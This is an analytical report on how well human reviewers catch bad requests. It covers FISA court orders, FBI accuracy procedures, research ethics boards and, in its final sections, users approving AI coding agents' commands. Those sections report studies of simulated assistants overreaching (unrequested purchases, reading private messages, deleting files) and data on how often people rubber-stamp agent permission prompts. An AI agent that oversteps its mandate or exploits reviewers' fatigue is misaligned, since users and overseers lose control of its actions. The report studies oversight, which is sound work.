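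Walton's 24.4% included changes to the information the government supplied, as well as changes to what the court authorised. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leaves out the first kind, so his figure is not directly comparable with its 26% and 39%. A 2015 law requires the yearly figures in the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

### What a modified order proves

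The administrators count only substantive modifications. For example, the court might shorten an order, require the government to report back, correct the description of a target, or tighten the minimisation procedures, which limit how the government collects, keeps and shares information about Americans. In a partial denial, the court approves some targets, places or methods of surveillance and rejects others.

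These decisions are better evidence of substantive review than the refusals in Utah. A judge could add a standard reporting requirement without reading much of a draft, but would need to know what was in it to approve surveillance of a suspect's phone and reject surveillance of their email.

We still can't work out the catch rate from the number of modifications. Suppose 20 of the 257 requests in 2025 targeted people the government had no good reason to monitor. The court could have approved all 20 and modified 82 other orders. The published figures don't show how many modifications arose from doubts about the case against the target. Government lawyers may also ask for more than they need because they expect the court to cut it back, and those cuts would count as modifications without making the surveillance better justified.

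The figures can also understate the court's scrutiny. If a judge questions whether there is probable cause and the government responds with more evidence, the administrators count a modification only if the proposed order also changes. Such a question could be the most useful part of the review, but the judge has to notice a gap to ask about it, and the government also supplies the answer.

### The Carter Page applications

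The FBI obtained its first order against Page in October 2016, while investigating possible links between Russia and the Trump campaign. The court renewed the order three times in 2017. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications.

The FBI relied partly on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. It overstated his reliability to the court, according to a later audit by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI gave the impression that prosecutors had considered his past information reliable enough to use in court, and that it had corroborated more of that information than it had. FBI rules required Steele's handling agent, who dealt with him for the bureau, to approve this description. Nobody obtained that approval, and the agent later told investigators he would have refused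 it.

The FBI also interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted Steele's reports on several critical issues. The Bureau kept relying on those reports when it applied to renew the surveillance.

According to the December 2019 report, the FBI also left out Page's past relationship with another US government agency. That agency had approved him as a contact from 2008 to 2013, and he had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. Those dealings look more suspicious to a judge who doesn't know that Page had reported them.

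The Justice Department later concluded that the misstatements and omissions in at least two of the four applications had led to surveillance without probable cause. The judges could not have learned this by reading the applications more carefully. A judge might have asked how much of Steele's information the FBI had confirmed, but would have had to rely on the FBI for the answer. The inspector general's staff found the problems because they could examine the FBI's records and interview its employees.

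The case therefore says little about whether the judges were attentive. An exhausted judge and a careful one could both have approved the applications.

### The FBI's own check on its facts

The FBI already had a procedure for preventing such errors. In November 2000, the court had raised concerns about mistakes in 75 counterterrorism applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which were meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate".

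Under these procedures, the agent on the case compiles a Woods File with a document supporting each factual statement in the application. If the application relies on an informant, the agent must confirm the description of the informant's reliability with the handling agent or another authorised person. A supervisor then checks the file, and both the agent and the supervisor sign a form confirming that the documents support every statement. When the FBI applies to renew an order, the agent must verify the old facts again as well as the new ones.

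The supervisor is therefore also a reviewer, with access to documents that the court does not normally see. If supervisors review well, the court has more reason to trust what it reads.

### What auditors found in 29 other applications

After the Page report, the inspector general's office examined whether the same failures were common. Its auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, all concerning US citizens or residents. They did not choose the applications at random, so the results do not give an error rate for all 3,399 such applications from those years.

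The auditors found failures to follow the Woods Procedures in all 29 applications. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of them, and in three of those cases it did not know whether a file had ever existed. While the audit was still under way, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported that the other 25 averaged about 20 apparent errors or inadequately supported facts, and that one had about 65.

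The court then ordered the government to find out how serious the problems were. The government reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. It classed an error as material if the error could have influenced the court's decision about probable cause.

| Government's report to the court | Applications covered | Material errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | 14 | 1 | 63 |
| 29 July 2020 | The remaining 15 | 1 | 138 |
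| 28 October 2020 | Additions to the earlier results | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 4 | 205 |

In one of the material errors, the FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a response from law enforcement. In another, it described a target as supporting a particular group when the evidence showed support for a cause. The third concerned how recently a target had used a financial account. In the fourth, the FBI omitted a required statement about an informant's reliability.

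Of the other 205 errors, 80 were wrong dates or typos. The rest included unsupported statements, information attributed to the wrong source, and facts that did not match the documents. For example, the FBI told the court that one target had returned from a country that was a counterintelligence concern, but the country in its records was on a different continent.

The first 14 applications contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which the government found 64, or 2.4%, to be wrong, unsupported or incomplete. Because each application contained about 190 statements on average, even this low rate meant an average of four or five errors per application.

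The auditors also identified 209 statements, separate from the 209 errors reported to the court, that lacked adequate support in the Woods File. The FBI later found the support elsewhere, but the supervisor was supposed to see the supporting documents before the application went to the court.

The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. This is some reassurance, but the department was assessing its own applications, and the auditors did not judge how serious the errors were. FBI field staff had denied that 30 of the problems were errors, but Justice Department lawyers overruled them. One of the 30 was a material omission, which the field office had dismissed as "subjective".

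The supervisors' checks left almost no record apart from a signature, so the auditors could not tell how thoroughly any supervisor had read a file. But more than 400 failures in 29 applications suggest that many supervisors had not checked every statement, even though they had access to the evidence.

Renewals made the problem worse. Some agents said they had verified only the new facts, because they had already checked the old ones for the first application. In one case, errors in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

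The FBI had evidence of these problems before the inspector general's audit. Horowitz examined 34 internal accuracy reports from the same eight offices, covering 42 applications. The reports listed about 390 problems in 39 of the applications, even though the offices had advance notice and time to gather documents. FBI headquarters had not analysed the reports together to check whether the Woods Procedures were working.

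The audit covered only applications from the later 2010s, so it cannot show whether agents and supervisors followed the procedures more carefully when they were new. If they did, this history may be an example of decay, in which a serious response to the court's concerns became a formality.

### Why a complete file can hide an omission

Even perfect compliance with the Woods Procedures would not ensure that the court had all the relevant facts. Suppose an agent writes an application with 190 factual statements and puts a supporting document for each one in the Woods File. The FBI's records contain an interview in which the main informant admits to making up part of his account, but the agent leaves it out of both the application and the file.

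The supervisor looks for the document that supports each statement. All 190 statements pass, and the supervisor signs the form. This check doesn't lead the supervisor to the interview. To find it, someone would have to start with the FBI's full records and ask which facts the judge needs to know. That takes longer and requires judgement about what would weaken the case.

Checking the file can reveal some omissions. For example, the FBI's application left out the context of the remarks meant to provoke law enforcement, but the supporting evidence included it. A checklist can also reveal that a required statement about an informant is missing. But neither method will reveal a document that is missing from the file and that no rule specifically required.

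The inspector general's audit had the same limitation, because its auditors compared applications with their Woods Files and did not search the FBI's other records for omitted facts. The 209 errors may therefore not include some of the most serious problems. The Justice Department began separate reviews for completeness only in May 2020, as part of its reforms after the Page case.

A simple calculation shows how missing information limits a court. Let *v* be the share of unjustified applications whose weakness is visible to the judge, and let *q* be the share of those that the judge refuses. If the judge approves all the applications whose weakness is hidden, the catch rate is

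*c* = *v* × *q*

Suppose the weakness is visible in 40% of unjustified applications and the judge notices a visible weakness half the time. The judge then catches 20% of unjustified applications. Perfect attention would raise this to 40%, the most possible without better evidence. Evidence that made the weakness visible in 80% of unjustified applications would also raise it to 40%, even if the judge still noticed only half of the visible weaknesses. Greater attention and better information can therefore be equally valuable, and a reviewer who lacks either one will miss most of the bad requests.

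The same limit applies to a user whose agent asks to remove temporary files without mentioning that the command also deletes a customer database.

### Approving rules instead of targets

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, allowed intelligence agencies to target foreigners outside the United States without the court approving each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Instead, the government submitted its rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and searching the data it collected. If the court found that the rules met the legal requirements, it could approve surveillance under them for up to a year.

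Section 702 surveillance had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024, according to ODNI. The Justice Department reports that between 500 and 999 people were targeted under individual orders for electronic surveillance in 2025.

The court's approval of a Section 702 programme is like a person's approval of a standing rule for an AI agent. The court can examine the rules closely and does not always accept them. According to ODNI, it refused a proposed programme against drug trafficking in February 2025, then approved a new counternarcotics programme in April. But approving a rule does not establish that an intelligence analyst will apply it correctly to a particular person, so someone has to check that separately.

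Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it. The surveillance continues under rules the court approved in March, because the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The March approval expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include a renewal in its annual defence bill. Some members want any renewal to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans' communications.

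If Congress does not act before the March rules expire, the government will generally need an individual order for each target it wants to monitor in this way. If it sought orders for even 1% of its 2025 targets, the court would receive about 3,500 extra applications, more than 13 times the number of surveillance and search requests the court handled that year.

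## Do review bodies weaken over time? Research ethics boards

The evidence on warrants and surveillance orders shows little about whether review bodies become less careful as they age. Research ethics boards seem a better test, because US law has required them since 1974 and critics have described several ways they may have weakened, but hardly anyone has measured the same boards twice.

### What the boards do

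In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began to record the course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers still had not offered it to the infected men when a news agency exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required organisations that applied for federal money for medical or behavioural research on people to set up an institutional review board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires a board to approve trials of the drugs and devices it regulates, whoever pays for them.

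*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the boards work. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It reads the protocol (the study's written plan) and the consent form participants will sign. It must check that the researchers have minimised the risks and will choose participants fairly, and that participants will know enough to decide whether to take part. The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it.

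The amount of review depends on the risk. A risk is minimal if the harm or discomfort is no greater or more likely than in daily life or a routine medical examination.

| Type of review | Studies | Who decides | Repeat review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | More than minimal risk, and trials of experimental drugs and devices | A majority of the board at a meeting, with a non-scientist present | At least once a year |
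| Expedited | Listed types with minimal risk | One experienced member | Generally none, unless FDA regulates the study |
| Exempt | For example, anonymous surveys | No board review, though someone other than the researcher should confirm the exemption | None |

### Refusals, changes and disagreements

There is no reliable national figure for how often boards refuse studies. The federal registry of boards records how many studies they review, but that is not enough to calculate a refusal rate. A refusal rate would also leave out researchers who give up after a board asks for more than they can provide, just as the count of final surveillance applications leaves out abandoned drafts.

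Ethics boards very often request changes rather than approve protocols as submitted. Lidz and colleagues watched 20 panels at ten large medical institutions review 104 protocols, according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews.

Boards also disagree with each other. Silberman and Kahn (2011) collected 52 studies of the burdens ethics review places on researchers and found that boards judging identical protocols sometimes asked for different or even incompatible changes. Some boards' decisions conflicted with federal guidance. This disagreement is further evidence that boards don't approve protocols automatically, but boards can disagree about harmless details and still all miss the same danger.

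GAO cites a 2017 and 2018 survey of 263 boards in which full review took an average of 25 days at government boards and 44 days at university boards. Unlike Utah's warrant records, these figures include the time a protocol spends waiting for the next meeting and the time researchers take to revise it, so they don't show how long a board spent discussing it.

### Consent forms and danger

Lidz and colleagues also found that panels did not discuss ways to reduce the risk in 21% of their reviews of studies with more than minimal risk. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks with the benefits, although federal rules allow a board to approve a study only if its risks are reasonable in relation to its benefits. Some members may have considered these questions before the meeting and seen no problem. But the panels rarely failed to discuss the consent form.

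One likely reason is that any member can spot a confusing sentence, whereas few can judge whether a dose is too high. Boards also have good reason to keep their paperwork in order, because outside inspectors pay close attention to it. When FDA sent boards warning letters or restricted their work after inspections between 2010 and 2021, the most common problems were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. In IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*, the bioethicist Robert Klitzman complains that the organisations that accredit boards look at the minutes and not at how a board evaluates risk.

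Still, a change to a consent form can concern a serious danger. In a trial at 22 US sites between 2004 and 2009, researchers randomly assigned premature babies to a higher or a lower range of oxygen levels, both within the medical guidelines of the time. Babies in the lower range were less likely to develop an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more likely to die. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees research supported by the federal health department, investigated the lead site and concluded in 2013 that the site's board had approved consent forms that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. Better wording might have led some parents to keep their babies out of the trial. The 88% figure includes both trivial edits and corrections as important as this one, so it doesn't measure how much of the boards' work protects anyone.

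The attention to consent forms doesn't seem to be new either. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress by GAO's head of special investigations, cites a 1996 report in which GAO noted that some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review, often mostly on the consent form. If boards once focused on danger and later shifted to documents, they had largely done so by 1996, and no earlier measurements show that they shifted at all.

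### Workload and lighter review

In 1998 the health department's inspector general warned that boards were reviewing too many protocols too quickly. The number of studies on human subjects rose every year from 2007, according to a publication that GAO cites. This doesn't necessarily mean that each study got less attention, because institutions can add boards or staff.

The federal registry's protocol counts are too unreliable to show which boards are overloaded. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered the same number of protocols for every board they ran. One of them had reported the combined total of its eight boards for each board, so it appeared to have reviewed eight times as many protocols as it had. OHRP does not verify the numbers. Without accurate counts, researchers can't test whether boards become less careful as their workload grows.

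The government has tried to reduce the workload with revised rules, most of which took effect in 2019. They exempt more types of study from review and drop the yearly repeat review for certain minimal-risk studies. Critics could call this erosion, since boards now examine less research. But people who want fewer approvals for AI agents recommend the same approach, so that reviewers can spend their time on the cases that need it.

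The right description depends on how well institutions sort the studies, just as the value of a filter for agents' actions depends on how many of the harmful ones it sends to the human reviewer. Suppose that extra time raises a board's catch rate from 60% to 80%, but 40% of dangerous studies slip into the exempt group. The board then stops only 48% of all dangerous studies, down from 60%, even though it has become more careful. To find out whether this has happened, someone would have to recheck a sample of the exempt studies.

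### Boards paid by the applicant

Companies can pay an independent board, one that belongs to no institution that conducts or sponsors research, to review their studies. Independent boards make up only 2% of all boards, but the share of FDA-regulated research on experimental drugs that they review rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when university boards reviewed 42%. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by halting research at universities, but the independent boards' share had already reached 41% in 2020.

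In 2021, two companies with private-equity investors, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the independent boards' share of this drug research, or about 44% of the total.

A company pays the board that reviews its study, and if it dislikes the decision, it can take its next study to another board. Police officers seeking a warrant may wait for a lenient judge to come on shift, but they don't pay the judge. Several experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve studies, and to do so quickly, to please clients.

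Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, compared with about 18 weeks at two institutional boards. Four boards are too few to generalise from, and the difference could have causes other than lax review. Independent boards often meet every week and pay their members, while university boards rely on volunteers with other jobs and may spend time trying to improve a study's design.

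FDA's inspections provide weak evidence of a difference in quality. FDA made its most serious finding, which calls for official action, in 7% of inspections of independent boards and 4% of inspections overall. The rate was 10% for boards that belonged to private organisations such as businesses and research foundations. But FDA does not choose boards at random, and many of these findings concern records and procedures.

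Defenders of independent boards point out that universities have conflicts of interest too. A university earns money from research, and its board may have to judge a study by a powerful colleague. IFP, a US think tank, argues that a board outside the university faces less of this pressure. It adds that an independent board may review hundreds of similar trials, whereas a university board may see one a year. In GAO's small sample, independent boards kept their reviewers apart from the business, for example by forbidding them to own shares in the company or by keeping sales staff off the board. Some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such precautions lead to more ethical decisions.

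Klitzman and colleagues tried to study how boards make decisions when one board reviews a trial for many sites. About 82% of the academic boards they approached agreed to take part, compared with 23% of the commercial boards and none of the largest for-profit ones. Boards that declined cited confidentiality or a lack of time. Advarra, a commercial board, told IRB Advisor that it supports research on ethics review and had taken part in a federally funded study of the same subject. Even so, outsiders know less about the largest for-profit boards, which review the most drug research, than about other boards.

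### One board for many sites

Traditionally, each hospital in a large trial asked its own board for approval. Since 2020, federal rules have required a single board for most research that the health department supports at more than one US institution. In 2022, FDA proposed a similar rule for the trials it regulates. *New State Of Brief Explores the Future of IRB Review* (2026), published in December by CTTI, a group that works to improve clinical trials, still describes that expansion as "potential".

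A single board avoids repeated work and contradictory demands, but it also removes chances to notice a danger. Suppose that ten hospitals' boards each have a 30% chance of noticing a particular problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 97%

A single board of the same quality has a 30% chance. Ten boards also raise more needless objections. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound study, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

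The real difference is probably smaller, because boards that read the same documents tend to miss the same things, and one hospital's warning did not bind the others. But a trial now depends much more on the quality of one board, and a company that pays for the review may be able to choose that board.

### The undercover test

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested ethics boards with a fake study. Its investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher and a device that surgeons would implant in women to help them heal after an operation. The device matched several of FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators forged the researcher's CV and medical licence, kept parts of the protocol vague and falsely stated that FDA had cleared the device for sale.

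They sent the protocol to three independent boards, which they had chosen because their initial paperwork was less burdensome than that of others. Kutz reported these responses:

| Board | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand; its minutes call the device "probably very safe" | Approved, 7–0 |
| 2 | Asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned; its manager feared infection and called the protocol "awful" | Rejected |
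| 3 | Asked for a surgical diagram and questioned the timing and location of the tests; a member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" | Rejected unanimously |

The investigators could not answer the second and third boards' questions, so they withdrew the protocol from both.

The first board read the documents, since it found fault with the consent form. But it took the false claim about FDA clearance as proof that it didn't need to assess the risk. A quick search of FDA's public database would have turned up no record of any clearance. The claim also made the device look like one that didn't need a separate application to FDA before the trial, so the company avoided FDA's review as well as the board's risk assessment.

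The other boards recognised the danger from the same protocol, so an attentive reviewer could see it. Nobody questioned the forged CV or licence. Like the judges in the Carter Page case, all three boards relied on the applicant for facts about the applicant, though they could have made their own enquiries.

Three decisions, two of them correct, are too few to estimate how often boards catch dangerous studies. Even if the three boards were typical, the result would be statistically consistent with a catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and they may not have been typical, because GAO had looked for boards with light paperwork. GAO also sent no sound study for comparison, so a board that rejected everything would have passed. The test does show how disagreement between boards can help a bad applicant, who needs only one approval. If each board independently catches 80% of dangerous studies,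 three boards will all refuse such a study only about half the time.

GAO also set up a fake board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it documents, hoping to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. Nobody at the fake board had medical expertise. Because the surgical trial was privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product, the board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency. Rules that took effect in July 2009 extended registration to boards that review FDA-regulated research.

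ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, in Colorado. Coast said in a statement that it had trusted its members' professional credentials and had been "mistaken despite the best of intentions". It announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. A board that depends on clients can therefore lose its business by approving studies too easily, but only if the lax approvals are discovered.

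### Why harm is a poor measure

Defenders can argue that the boards do most of their good before they review anything, because researchers who expect a review may drop dangerous plans. Nobody has shown how often this happens. A research consortium at the University of Pennsylvania says the burdens of ethics review are well studied but its benefits are not, partly because harm that a board prevented is hard to observe.

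Counting the participants who come to harm would not solve this. In OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the record of a federal webinar, Luke Gelinas, who chairs a board at Advarra, argues that people may suffer harm in a well-reviewed study and escape it in a badly reviewed one. For example, suppose that a careful board reduces each participant's risk of serious injury to 1%, while a careless board leaves it at 2%. In a study with 50 participants, the probability that at least one is injured is

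1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% under the careful board

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% under the careless board

One injured participant is therefore only weak evidence of a careless review, and more than a third of the careless board's studies would injure nobody. The difference in injuries would show across hundreds of comparable studies, but studies vary greatly in how dangerous they are to begin with.

GAO found no validated measure of how well boards protect people, and the 2024 webinar confirmed there was still none. On this point, GAO cites four reviews of the literature and of assessment tools, including Lura Abbott and Christine Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that studies of staffing, speed and consistency can't show whether boards work unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights.

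Inspections fill little of this gap. FDA inspectors review at most three protocols per visit. OHRP sends eight to ten people, who read 30 to 50 studies and sit in on a board meeting, but it completed only 88 inspections between 2010 and 2021. Only 29 of these were routine, meaning that nobody had reported the board, and in about half of those OHRP found that the board had broken the rules.

### Measuring the same boards twice

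Observing decay would require comparing the same boards at different dates. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published up to March 2014, but only two followed anything over time. One checked how many of the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978 were completed or abandoned. The other counted the projects that a committee received and the changes it required. Neither could show whether a committee's judgement had become worse, and Nicholls and colleagues concluded that the research did not allow any analysis of change.

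A few measurements have been repeated, and they show improvement. In a 2005 survey of board members at academic institutions, 45% admitted that they did not always disclose their conflicts of interest. Among members with conflicts in 2014, 20% admitted this, though a quarter had voted on a study in which they had an interest. Members may underreport such behaviour, but they had the same reason to do so in both surveys.

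*Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* followed committees that oversee research on animals at US Veterans Affairs facilities. The committees failed to complete 5.6% of repeat reviews on time in 2011 and 2.7% in 2015. Each facility received its own results and the national average every year, which may have encouraged the slow ones to improve. Reviews completed on time are not necessarily careful, but this trend does not fit the idea that routine tasks inevitably get neglected over time.

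*Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* provides weak evidence that boards do weaken over time. Of the 26 boards that answered a survey in 2021 and 2022, those less than ten years old tended to score higher on a self-assessment than older ones. The older boards may have declined, or the newer ones may have started with better funding and clearer rules, and a survey from a single period can't distinguish the two.

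The clearest decline is in US government inspections of boards. FDA completed 195 inspections in 2010 and 100 in 2019, and OHRP's total fell from 15 to 3. Both declines began before the pandemic stopped most visits. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for stricter oversight, says the two agencies rely largely on boards to report their own violations.

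## Do people catch dangerous agent actions?

GAO tested three ethics boards with a fake study. Researchers studying AI agents can show a dangerous request to hundreds of reviewers, and companies that make agents can measure how users respond to real requests.

### What users do with real prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic interpreted the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone does not show how many approvals are reflexive or how many commands are safe.

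Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier article, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. This could be because people grew more careless or because the agent improved and proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

Users reject 39% of plans, but perhaps more often because they dislike the design than because they see a danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

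Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as one allowing all `python` commands. It is unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so between a quarter and a half of users had given the agent almost unlimited freedom to run commands.

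62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for a typed command. The 97% excludes every action these choices allowed.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested what people catch more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor planted one clearly dangerous command in each coding session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Approving the command did no damage, because the vendor had changed only the text of the prompt.

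Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts of where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the 89.0% that auto mode would have stopped alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so people tended to miss the same commands that auto mode did.

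Auto mode's catch rate stayed the same throughout a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that approval decays within a session. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may include more people who approved quickly from the start, because a tester who reads every command gets through fewer prompts in an hour.

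Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which would help explain the drop. Suppose they refused 3% of them early in a session, the same share of prompts that ordinary users refuse. With a catch rate of 17%, that gives a *d′* of about 0.9. If they still refused 3% after 50 prompts, *d′* had fallen to about 0.2, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But if they refused only 0.5% by then, *d′* was still about 0.9, and they had only become less willing to refuse.

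The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own code, so some may have assumed, correctly, that no command could do any harm. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was watching. The lack of risk probably had the larger effect, so 13.6% may understate how often people catch dangerous commands on systems they care about. But even if the true rate were three times as high, users would still approve most dangerous commands.

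Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. It has not published the planted commands, and "clearly dangerous" ones may be easier for an automatic check to catch than real mistakes. The original version of auto mode caught 83% of real cases of overreach. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

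### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were doing their own work. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

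Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions had real stakes, but users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic advises people to personally review actions that change live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work in which a mistake could reach severity 7. Serious harm could then have been more common in those sessions even if people reviewed commands better than the model did.

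The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic doesn't report what share of each type it flagged. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, though it shows that serious harm got past manual approval in real use.

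### Supervising an assistant for a day

Ordinary people did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested.

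One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. In a group of 44, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed on the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. These are the shares of prompts about overreach that each group approved:

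| Overreach | Approved every action | Model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
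| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had to approve each action caught 59.7% of the overreach and refused only 6% of the necessary actions, so they were reviewing the actions substantively. Their catch rate rises to 68% if the call to the airport isn't counted as overreach, since many people would be glad of it.

People did not catch more overreach when they saw fewer and more suspicious prompts. The group with the model as a filter answered ten prompts instead of 18, and 70% of those prompts were about overreach instead of 39%, but the group caught only about 54%. However, 18 prompts in an 11-minute session are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about someone who answers hundreds a day.

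In the group that wrote rules, 60% of all overreach went ahead, about 20 percentage points more than in the group that approved every action. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the gap was similar among earlier participants. The difference between the rules group and the group with the model was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

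The rules rarely decided anything. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. This is what happened to the 245 attempts at overreach in their sessions:

- "Ask" rules sent 199 to a prompt, where people approved 133 and refused 66.
- "Never" rules blocked 31.
- "Allow" rules let 15 go ahead.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it may feel like setting a limit. Some people later approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how an assistant should handle similar situations. In 56 cases, someone answered "never", then chose "ask" as the rule and was prompted to approve or deny the action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

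People may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. "Never spend money" would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Breadth doesn't explain the rules for private information, where 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". Both actions in that category were overreach, although participants could not have known this in advance.

Yan's study can't show why people with rules approved more at the prompt. They may have assumed that an action their rules had let through was more likely to be acceptable. They felt no less in control than the other groups, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to how well a gate protects them.

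### Why the catch rates differ

Hossain and colleagues also measured how often people refuse both harmful and acceptable requests. Here are their figures for conventional prompts beside those of the other two studies:

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Catch rate | False-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per coding session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
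| Yan | 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

The difference in how often harmful requests appeared probably explains much of the gap, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a request are equally bad, a reviewer who expects one harmful request in 50 should want evidence about 30 times as strong before refusing as one who expects 7 in 18. Yan's participants could soon learn that the assistant often went too far, while Anthropic's testers had no such warning.

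Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue could have built up, so the number of prompts matters less than one might expect. But the testers may already have been used to clicking through messages after years of using other software.

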